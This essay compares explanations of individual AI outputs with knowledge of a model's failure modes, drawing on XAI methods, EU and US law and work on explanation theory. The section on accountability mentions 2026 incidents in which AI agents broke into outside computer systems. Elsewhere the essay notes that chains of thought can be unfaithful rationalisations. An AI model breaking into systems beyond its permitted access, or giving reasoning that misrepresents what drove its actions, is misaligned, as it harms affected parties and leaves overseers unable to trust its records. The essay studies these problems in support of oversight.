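# Explaining a Model's Individual Outputs versus Understanding Its Failure Modes

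## Two questions an overseer can ask about a model

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort medical scans, score loan applications and write software, often with a person assigned to oversee them. Such a system is built around a model, a program that derives its behaviour from training data. Nobody wrote down the rules it follows, so an overseer can't simply look them up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. On this account, an overseer needs the power to intervene and enough understanding to recognise when to do so.

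An overseer can ask two questions to understand a model. The first is why the model gave a particular output for a particular input, and the answer is an output explanation. The second is under what conditions the model will go wrong, and the answer is an account of its failure modes. For example, a radiologist puzzled by the result for one patient wants an output explanation, while hospital managers deciding whether to install the software want to know its failure modes.

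*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes nearly the same distinction, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for a new programme at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, lists six questions that users have about AI systems, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" Gunning planned for an explainable model with a well-designed interface to let the user answer all six. But an overseer can answer either of these two questions without being able to answer the other, because an output explanation concerns a single event, while a failure mode concerns a frequency over many events.

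### What counts as a failure mode

Engineers used the term "failure mode" long before machine learning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts the standard definitions, in which a failure occurs when a system can no longer perform a required function within its limits, and a failure mode is the form in which the failure appears. These definitions suit a pump, which works until it leaks or seizes. But a learned model, while it is running, is usually right on most inputs and wrong on some, so an overseer needs to know which kinds of input it tends to get wrong.

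For an overseer, a failure mode is a condition C under which the model's error rate, P(error | C), is well above its overall error rate, P(error), together with the reason, if known. P(error | C) is the share of wrong outputs among the inputs that meet C. What counts as "well above" depends on how much harm an error does and how many inputs the rate is based on. Two errors in four inputs give a rate of 50%, for example, but four inputs are too few to draw much of a conclusion.

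C also has to be something a person can state and check. The set of all the inputs a model got wrong has an error rate of 100%, but it is useless because nobody could tell whether the next input belongs in it. Researchers who search data for weak spots therefore ask for coherence as well as a high error rate, as in the definition of a "slice" (a subset of the data) in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They disagree about what coherence is. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires the slice to be united by a concept that people understand. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) requires the model's predictions in the slice to be wrong for the same reasons. Images that share a visible feature can meet the first requirement but not the second, because the model may get them wrong for different reasons.

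Recent papers on language models show the same disagreement. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one wrong answer, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of wrong answers with a common mechanism or cause. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) requires only a minimal condition whose presence makes a wrong answer more likely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a practical test, assigning two incidents to one mode if the same concrete mitigation could detect or prevent both.

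The reason should arguably be optional, because an overseer can act on a condition before anyone has worked out the cause, for instance by sending every input that meets it to a human. But a condition without a reason may not reliably predict failures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that an automated search can find a cluster of errors and give it a sensible name, even though the model may do well on the full set of inputs that fit the name. An overseer can check for this by collecting new inputs using only the condition and counting the errors again.

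### An invented example

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, and 300 of them carry a small tag that one hospital places in the corner of its images. The numbers here are invented.

| | Radiographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tag | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Without the tag | 9,700 | 485 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 605 | 6.05% |

A manager who looks only at the bottom row sees that the model is right about 94% of the time, but not that the tagged images, which are 3% of the total, account for about 20% of the errors. "The image carries the tag" is a failure mode as just defined, but nothing so far explains why the model errs more often on these images.

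Suppose the overseer has a perfect explanation of one untagged case. The model reported pneumonia because of a pale patch low in the left lung. This explanation is correct, but it contains no information about the tag because the image had none. Explaining ten radiographs drawn at random would probably not reveal the tag either, since the chance that none of them carries it is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. If the overseer draws the ten from the 605 errors instead, the chance of missing the tag falls to about 11%. But somebody must already know which outputs were wrong, and even if the tag turns up in two of the ten explanations, that is only a reason to investigate further, because ten cases are too few to estimate a rate.

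Conversely, knowing how often a model fails does not explain a particular failure. Suppose the overseer knows the 40% figure and wants to know whether the tag caused the model to misread one patient's radiograph. At the ordinary error rate of 5%, the model would have misread 15 of the 300 tagged images anyway, so perhaps 15 of the 120 errors had nothing to do with the tag, and the overseer cannot tell from the table which 15. Even that estimate assumes that the tagged patients are otherwise like the rest. If the hospital tags only images from a portable machine, which it uses for patients too ill to stand, blur could be causing the errors instead of the tag. The 40% rate is still ample reason to have a person recheck every tagged image.

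The two kinds of understanding help each other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist and was 94% accurate on posts it had not seen in training. An explanation of its output for a single post picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class. On web pages gathered from elsewhere, the classifier was 57.3% accurate. The explanation of one output gave reason to suspect a problem, and counting showed how widespread it was. Because "Posting" was so common, an overseer had far more chances to notice it than they would with a tag that appeared on 3% of images.

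### Local and global, faithful and plausible

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation of one prediction local and an explanation of the whole model's behaviour global. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the global kind with the equations of an epidemic model, from which a reader can work out what happens at any infection and recovery rates. Usually, nobody can write down a comparable description of a large neural network. According to MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, this difficulty pushed researchers towards local methods. In the same article, the computer scientist Yilun Zhou warns that people tend to overgeneralise from local explanations.

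A global explanation may not reveal a model's failure modes, since an accurate summary of what usually drives its outputs could omit a tag that appears on 3% of inputs. Conversely, the table above shows where a failure occurs without explaining any mechanism. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) takes a more hopeful view of local explanations, in which accumulated local evidence can gradually reveal global tendencies. The radiograph arithmetic suggests that much depends on which cases someone chooses to accumulate.

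Most explanations of large models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure or the model itself produces them after the output. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) dismisses those from separate procedures as approximations of what a system outputs, with no formal connection to the original model. That is too sweeping, because some of these procedures compute their results from the model's internal quantities. Still, the underlying worry is sound, and there are standard terms for discussing it.

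Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model produced its output. They imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

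They also show why the difference is hard to detect from the outside. Suppose a tool is meant to highlight the words that influenced a model's output, but it actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though no highlight would reflect anything the model did. Better decisions by users are therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful, and an unfaithful explanation could still be useful to someone who only has to accept or reject an output.

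People also cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) support the same doubt by arguing that if a simpler stand-in matched the original model completely, people could read the stand-in and the original would no longer be opaque.

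Language models add a complication because they can write their own explanations. A self-explanation is a model's statement of its reasons, and a chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Both tend to be fluent, so they easily sound plausible. Unlike a statement written afterwards, a chain of thought could have shaped the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether it did, and Yang cites earlier studies in which chains of thought often served as rationalisations.

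Methods also differ in the access they require. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also inspect its internals, the numbers inside the network. An engineer can have all of those numbers and still be unable to interpret them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that methods tied to a model's internals ground their results in its actual structure but need full access to it, which a hospital that rents its software may not have. Either kind of method can address either of the overseer's questions. The radiograph table, for example, required only the model's outputs and the correct diagnoses.

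### From LIME to models that state their own reasons

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency's call for research proposals, recounts that early AI systems, which reasoned with symbols, could print a trace of their inference steps but were expensive to build and broke down in messy real conditions. The learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, a black-box method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that input. They wrote that one such explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and proposed showing users a varied selection. DARPA's call cited LIME as an example of a promising strategy. The agency's programme started in May 2017 with 11 teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation.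 Its definition of an explainable system covered both of the overseer's questions from the start. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency expected such a system to give its rationale, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future.

Ten years later the field has many critics. Afroogh and colleagues credit the programme with making post-hoc methods mainstream, but they cite a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 which found that most gave shallow explanations. They would rather see experts verify outputs in practice. They object to using explanations to win users' trust, but accept that the same tools help developers with debugging. Language models now offer reasons in ordinary prose, and many of them work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using other software. When an agent fails,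 an overseer may face thousands of explanations of separate components. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that these explanations, even together, do not explain why the whole system failed.

### Five decisions

What an overseer needs to understand depends on what the overseer has to decide. Five decisions cover most of the work:

- Accept one output. A radiologist signs the model's report on a patient or corrects it. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight.
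- Answer an affected person. A patient or a rejected borrower asks why the decision went as it did, perhaps in order to contest it.
- Release a model. Someone decides whether it is fit for use at all, on data that may differ from the data in its tests.
- Monitor it. Staff watch its performance over weeks or months, for instance for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.
- Investigate and repair it. After an error, or a run of errors, developers look for the cause and then retrain or redesign the system, or change how people use it.

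Dhar and colleagues assign local explanations to the operators who use a model's outputs and the people those outputs affect, and global explanations to developers and auditors. This is a reasonable first guess, but a person's job title is a poor guide to which kind they need. A developer investigating one strange output may want a local explanation, as *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* allows, and a radiologist about to sign a report on a tagged image would benefit from knowing about the 40%.

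## What law and ethics ask overseers to know

European law requires both kinds of understanding, but mostly for different people. Someone affected by a decision can demand the reasons for it, while the staff who oversee the system must understand its limits. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of giving reasons outweigh the drawbacks once a model has passed good tests.

### Reasons for a single decision

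The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

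It does, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman, CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

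The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so the company can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation. The company must meet these requirements even if the system is complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

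CK would still have had trouble checking what the company told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, her own value on each factor, and a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list she could have tested the explanation against other cases. The CJEU did not require the explanation to include such a list. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the protected material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In some cases, then, only the regulator or court will be able to check the reasons the person receives.

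The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because a clerk who reads a credit score and signs the refusal has arguably made the decision. The CJEU had already narrowed this gap in 2023 with its *SCHUFA* ruling. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the ruling treats a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

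The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more of the gap. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, concerns decisions that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases on the system's output. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. A commentary from AlgoSoc, written before the Act's adoption, questions how much this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but concludes that it can still be useful. The wording is weaker than the CJEU's in one respect, because a bank might satisfy Article 86 by describing how much weight its staff gave to a score, without knowing why the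 model produced that score.

US law on credit is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or explains how to get them. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to be factors the scoring system actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how many more years would have been enough.

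### Knowledge of limits and failures

Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act deal mainly with a system's limits. *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that state its accuracy, any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy, and the circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. These circumstances resemble condition C in the definition of a failure mode. If the invented X-ray model came under this article and its provider knew about the hospital tag, the instructions would have to mention the tag.

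The same list includes information relevant to explaining an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system can't explain its outputs may have nothing to add. The list also includes performance on particular groups of people, but only "when appropriate". That is unfortunate, because models often fail specifically on certain groups.

*Article 14* concerns the human overseer. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

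- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

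Only the duty about interpreting outputs comes close to requiring an output explanation, and an overseer could meet it without one. A radiologist can interpret a score of 0.8 correctly by knowing that about eight in ten patients with that score have pneumonia, without knowing why the model gave it. The power to override is harder to use without knowing the reasons for an output. The radiologist cannot tell from the 40% error rate on tagged images which results to reverse. Experiments can test whether explanations help people pick out the wrong outputs.

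*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of over-reliance and a proper understanding of limitations as parts of effective oversight. It also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules. Article 14 does not specify how to check that an overseer has this understanding. A signature on a training form is easy to obtain, so a better check would be to give the overseer a set of cases, some of which meet a known failure condition, and count how many of those the overseer flags.

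Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and resilience against errors and attacks. It sets no numerical threshold and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions, but they could meet that requirement with a single average that hides a failure mode, as the X-ray model's 94% accuracy did. Whether the instructions reveal such failures therefore depends largely on how seriously providers take Article 13's requirement to describe the circumstances that can affect accuracy.

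### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties in Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of EU amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that credit assessment is among these uses. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the Omnibus are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

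| Provision | Who gets the information | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Affected person | How the system used their data | In force |
| US Regulation B | Refused credit applicant | Specific principal reasons | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Deployer | Accuracy and the circumstances that affect it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
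| AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseer | Capacities, limitations and signs of malfunction | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The delay therefore affects the rules on knowing a system's failures. A European refused by a bank's software can already demand reasons, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to tell the bank's staff when that software tends to go wrong. Some systems may never come under these articles, because the Omnibus exempts those already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

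The Act's amended provision on dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not make clear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027.

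The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty that had applied since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

### The argument from tested reliability

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that a doctor can reasonably rely on a model that nobody can explain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

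1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism.
2. When medicine has had theories about mechanisms, they have often been incomplete or wrong.
3. Careful trials can show that a treatment works, whatever the theory.
4. So where causal knowledge is poor, verified accuracy at a specific task matters more than an explanation.

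Krishnan (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Interpretability* without relying on medicine. People want interpretable models for further purposes, such as justifying belief in an output or detecting discrimination, and they can pursue each of these in other ways. A good track record can justify belief, and comparing outcomes across groups can expose discrimination. Interpretability is then one tool among several, and overseers have no special reason to prefer it.

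The argument is weaker for a refused loan than for a drug, because the lender cannot observe all the outcomes. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, accepts 8,000, and sees 400 of those borrowers default. It knows that 5% of its acceptances were mistakes, but not how many of the 2,000 people it refused would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of applicants whom the model would reject, but that costs money. Until the bank does so, the model's reliability has been tested only on people who got loans. Even if only 1% of refusals were wrong, the people wrongly refused would have no way to discover the error.

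For the release of a general-purpose model, by contrast, London and Krishnan seem right about what kind of evidence matters. An explanation of one answer gives very little information about the millions of others the model will go on to produce. But London's conclusion depends on tests for a specific task, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks. The developer must choose what to test, and users will use the model for other tasks too.

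Article 55 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to evaluate them and test them adversarially, but not to explain particular outputs. The Omnibus delayed the duties in Articles 13 to 15 but not this one, which has applied since August 2025. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, so the text alone is unlikely to settle how much testing is enough.

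### Explanations as a means of contesting decisions

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from the interests of people judged by institutions. Banks, employers and public agencies make decisions that shape people's lives and are hard to avoid. To look after their own interests, people must be able to plan for a good result and object to a bad one. They need explanations to do either, so they have a claim to explanations, although other considerations can sometimes outweigh that claim.

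Vredenburgh's argument is compatible with most of London's, because London asks whether a doctor should rely on a model and Vredenburgh asks what an institution owes the people it decides about. The two conflict only when the more accurate model can't supply reasons. Someone must then decide how much accuracy to give up so that people can object to decisions, and neither argument determines how much.

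How much an explanation helps depends on the grounds for the objection. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, warns that people cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or erroneous algorithmic decisions if they get no insight into them. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment in March. If she made that payment, the explanation shows her a mistake in her file that no accuracy figure would have revealed, and she can prove that she paid and demand a new decision.

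Now suppose her file is correct, and the bank tells her a longer credit history would have changed the result. She moved to the country two years ago. The explanation is faithful, and she can use it to do better next time, but she can't tell from it whether the model wrongly refuses recent arrivals more often than other people. She would need error rates for different groups to argue that it does. Under Article 13 that information goes to the bank, if the provider considers it appropriate, and not to her. So a person contesting a decision may need to know about failure modes as well as reasons.

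The bank also chooses which explanation to give. Several changes might each have reversed the refusal, such as a higher income, a longer history or a different postcode, and the bank could truthfully report the income and leave out the postcode. Dhar and colleagues stress that explanation is never ethically neutral, because whoever designs it decides who gets to understand the system and how accountability is distributed. The US commentary addresses this problem by forbidding lenders to leave out a principal reason. The CJEU suggested varying the data but did not say how many variations the company must report.

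A post-hoc explanation may also be unfaithful in this applicant's case. Counterfactuals are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can change the income on the application, run it again and see whether the answer changes. A bare list of important factors can't be tested this directly. The applicant normally has no access to the model, so in practice the bank, a regulator or a court-appointed expert has to run the test. A post-hoc explanation is much more useful for contesting a decision if somebody independent can test it.

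### Interpretable models and the comparison with people

Rudin (2019) would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for such decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues, as Afroogh and colleagues do, that no separate explanation can match an opaque model in every case. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is in that 10%. For data in tables with meaningful columns, a model simple enough to read can often match the accuracy of a complex one. Rudin concludes that when it can, nobody should use the opaque model for a high-stakes decision.

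Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. For everyone else they predict no arrest. Rudin reports that the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have consulted.

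Credit data also comes in tables, so the argument applies well to the refused loan. With a readable scorecard, the applicant can see exactly where she lost points, the bank cannot pick a flattering reason, and a regulator can see how the model treats everybody. Reading an interpretable model fully explains why it gave an output, but only helps in finding out when it goes wrong, because nobody can read its error rate from its rules. For example, anyone can see that Rudin's rules flag every man of 19, but somebody must follow those men up to learn how many are never arrested again.

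Rudin's argument has little bearing on the release of a general-purpose model, because no readable model can write software or hold a conversation nearly as well. It does apply to how people use such a model after release. For example, a bank that could use a scorecard would need a good reason to have a language model decide on loans instead.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics of opaque AI ask more of it than they ask of people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that human decision-makers are often opaque too, even to themselves. When people justify a decision, they cite aims and beliefs, and nobody asks them to describe how their brains work. So the justification of an algorithm's decision should also give reasons at that level, and not have to describe the system's internal structure.

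This fits the CJEU's view that a formula is not an explanation. A loan officer would tell CK that her income was too low, and she could reasonably expect the same from software. However, a flaw in a widely used model affects everyone the model scores, and in the same way, while a prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants at one branch. That is a good reason to test models more thoroughly than people, but not obviously a reason to demand deeper explanations from them. The comparison with human workers is less useful for general-purpose models, because no person does so many different jobs for so many people at once.

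### Accountability for systems that act

The arguments so far concern models that produce an output for a person to use. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) concerns AI agents, and opens with a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents from several developers broke into outside computer systems. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI less scrutable in order to make it more capable.

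One defense of this position appeals to accountability. To hold a company responsible for harm its agent caused, investigators must establish what the agent did, what led it to do so, and whether the company could have prevented it. A failure rate from earlier tests can't settle those questions, because the agent may have taken thousands of steps in an episode that will never recur exactly. Investigators therefore need a record they can follow of what the agent did. If a more capable design would make such a record impossible, that is a reason not to build it, even if it does better on every test.

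This argument raises a concern about releasing a general-purpose model that London's argument leaves out, which is that a developer could know the model's failure rates in detail and still be unable to reconstruct an incident after release. The concern matters less for the refused loan, where the model takes a single step and the bank can store the input and run it again. The argument's weak point is its reliance on records. Logs of an agent's actions are fairly easy to verify, but evidence of why it acted comes largely from its chain of thought, and investigators who rely on an unfaithful chain of thought could blame the wrong cause.

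## What one explanation can reveal in theory

An explanation of one output can be completely faithful and still reveal almost nothing about how the model handles other inputs. Computer scientists have proved this for the most widely used post-hoc methods, although the proofs depend on what the overseer already knows about the model. Testing is also limited, because a long run of correct answers can't rule out a sufficiently rare failure.

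### How four kinds of explanation work

Suppose a lender's model looks at two facts about an applicant: whether her income is high or low, and whether her credit history is long or short. All four combinations are equally common. The model gives a score from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The lender could be using either of two models, both invented here:

| Income | Credit history | Score from model A | Score from model B |
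|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High | Short | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Low | Long | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Low | Short | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An applicant with a low income and a short history scores 0.1 under either model, and the lender refuses her.

A gradient explanation gives the slope of the model's score at a given input, which is how fast the score would change if one feature changed very slightly. It requires features that vary smoothly, such as income in euros. For a neural network, software can compute the slope exactly. LIME's simple model gives something similar.

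SHAP, which borrows its method from game theory, takes the difference between her score and the average score and divides it among the features. Let v(J) be the average score when the features in a set J keep her values and the others vary as they do in the population. The share of feature j is

Φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where d is the number of features, |J| is the number of features in J, and the sum runs over every set J that leaves out j. In other words, add the features one at a time in every possible order, and average the change in v when j arrives.

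With two features there are two orders. Under model A the average score is 0.45. Holding income at her low value brings it to 0.2, holding credit history at her short value brings it to 0.3, and holding both gives her score, 0.1. Income lowers the score by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is the mean of the two effects, −0.225. History lowers the score by 0.15 or 0.1, so its share is −0.125. The two shares add up to −0.35, which is her score minus the average.

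Model B gives the same shares. Its average is also 0.45, but fixing her income gives 0.4 and fixing her history gives 0.5. Income therefore changes the score by −0.05 if it is fixed first and −0.4 if it is fixed second, and history by +0.05 or −0.3. The applicant gets the same score and the same faithful explanation from both models. If she comes back with a high income and a long history, model A will score her 0.9 and model B 0.1.

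An anchor is a rule about the input that usually settles the decision, such as "income is low". Its coverage is the share of people who meet the rule, here 50%. Its precision is the share of those people who get the same decision she did. Precision is 100% under model A and 50% under model B, so this explanation would distinguish the two models.

A counterfactual is an input that gets the opposite decision. "With a high income you would have got the loan" is true under both models. Under model B, however, it is true only while her history stays short, and she may need years to raise her income. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that people who act on a counterfactual often assume it will still hold if other features change a little. They call the closest input with the opposite decision a strong counterfactual, and any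 input with the opposite decision a weak one. Programs that search for counterfactuals take shortcuts, so in practice they deliver weak ones.

### How far an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues measure an explanation by what an observer can rule out with it. The observer begins with a class of functions that the model might belong to, such as all decision trees. (A decision tree asks a chain of yes-or-no questions about single features, and everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, gets the same score.) The observer then proceeds as follows:

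1. See the model's prediction for one input, and discard every function that predicts something else there.
2. See the explanation, and discard every function for which that explanation would be wrong.
3. Draw a random sample of other inputs, and compare the sets of predictions that the remaining functions could make on it before and after step 2.

The explanation is informative if, with nonzero probability, the functions left after step 2 can label the sample in fewer ways than those left after step 1.

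The third step is needed because an explanation can rule out functions without teaching the observer anything. A decision tree's score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. A zero gradient rules out only the trees that split exactly at the applicant's input, and other trees can match the excluded ones on any random sample. The observer's prior knowledge matters too. If she knows that the model is linear, one prediction and one gradient determine it, but if she already knew all its slopes, the gradient adds nothing.

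For smooth functions in general, the gradient at one point doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere. In a random sample, no point will fall exactly on the applicant's input, so some small ball around it contains no sample points. Any smooth function that makes the right prediction at her input can be bent inside this ball to have the reported gradient there, while staying smooth and unchanged outside the ball. The new function fits the explanation and makes the same predictions on the sample as the old one. Since this works for any starting function, the explanation rules out no set of predictions on the sample. Capping the slope doesn't change this, because tiny, rapid ripples can change the gradient at one point while barely moving the score.

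Capping the curvature does help, because then the slope can't change quickly. If the slope is s and changes by at most β per unit of distance, moving a distance r uphill raises the score by at least sr − βr²/2. Suppose the score rises by 0.02 per €1,000 of income, and this slope can change by at most 0.004 with each further €1,000. Then a raise of €5,000 adds at least 0.05 to the score, and any raise below €10,000 is certain to increase it, but a larger one might not.

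The other methods follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with capped slope | Functions with capped slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor, precision 100% | | Trees of any depth |
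| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees up to a known depth; functions with capped slope, if the observer also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

SHAP values for an input depend only on the overall average score and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never includes such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions on the sample and still produce the reported SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it can't fit arbitrary predictions on a large enough sample.

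A Lipschitz bound caps how quickly a model's score can change as its inputs change. Suppose the cap is 0.02 per €1,000 of income, and a lender reports a counterfactual that differs from the applicant only in income and scores 0.7. The score can't fall below the 0.5 threshold within €10,000 of that income, so the observer learns about a range of incomes. A strong counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different decision. Every closer input must therefore get the original decision, so the observer learns about a range of inputs even without a Lipschitz bound. If a lender gives the kind of counterfactual explanation the CJEU suggested, it reveals more by guaranteeing that the change is the closest one than by reporting whichever change its software found.

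Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations for high-stakes decisions should come with extra information, such as a limit on how fast the gradient changes nearby. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints in debugging. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier was such a hint.

In this framework, any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or weak counterfactuals remains uninformative for the same flexible classes of function, and so does any finite number of imprecise anchors that don't overlap. This is because a function can satisfy each explanation by changing on an arbitrarily small part of the input space. This seems to count against the hope that local evidence will gradually add up to an understanding of the whole function.

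But the standard is strict, because the observer may discard a function only if it is certainly wrong. An anchor with 95% precision counts as uninformative for deep trees, since the exceptions could be anywhere. Yet an overseer could use that anchor to predict the decision in a random case it covers and be right 95% of the time. By the same standard, a million observed predictions would be uninformative about the next input, because a flexible enough function could match them all and do anything elsewhere. Testing is useful because it supports probable conclusions about random cases. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their framework to future research. Without one, their theorem doesn't show that a large random collection of explanations is worthless.

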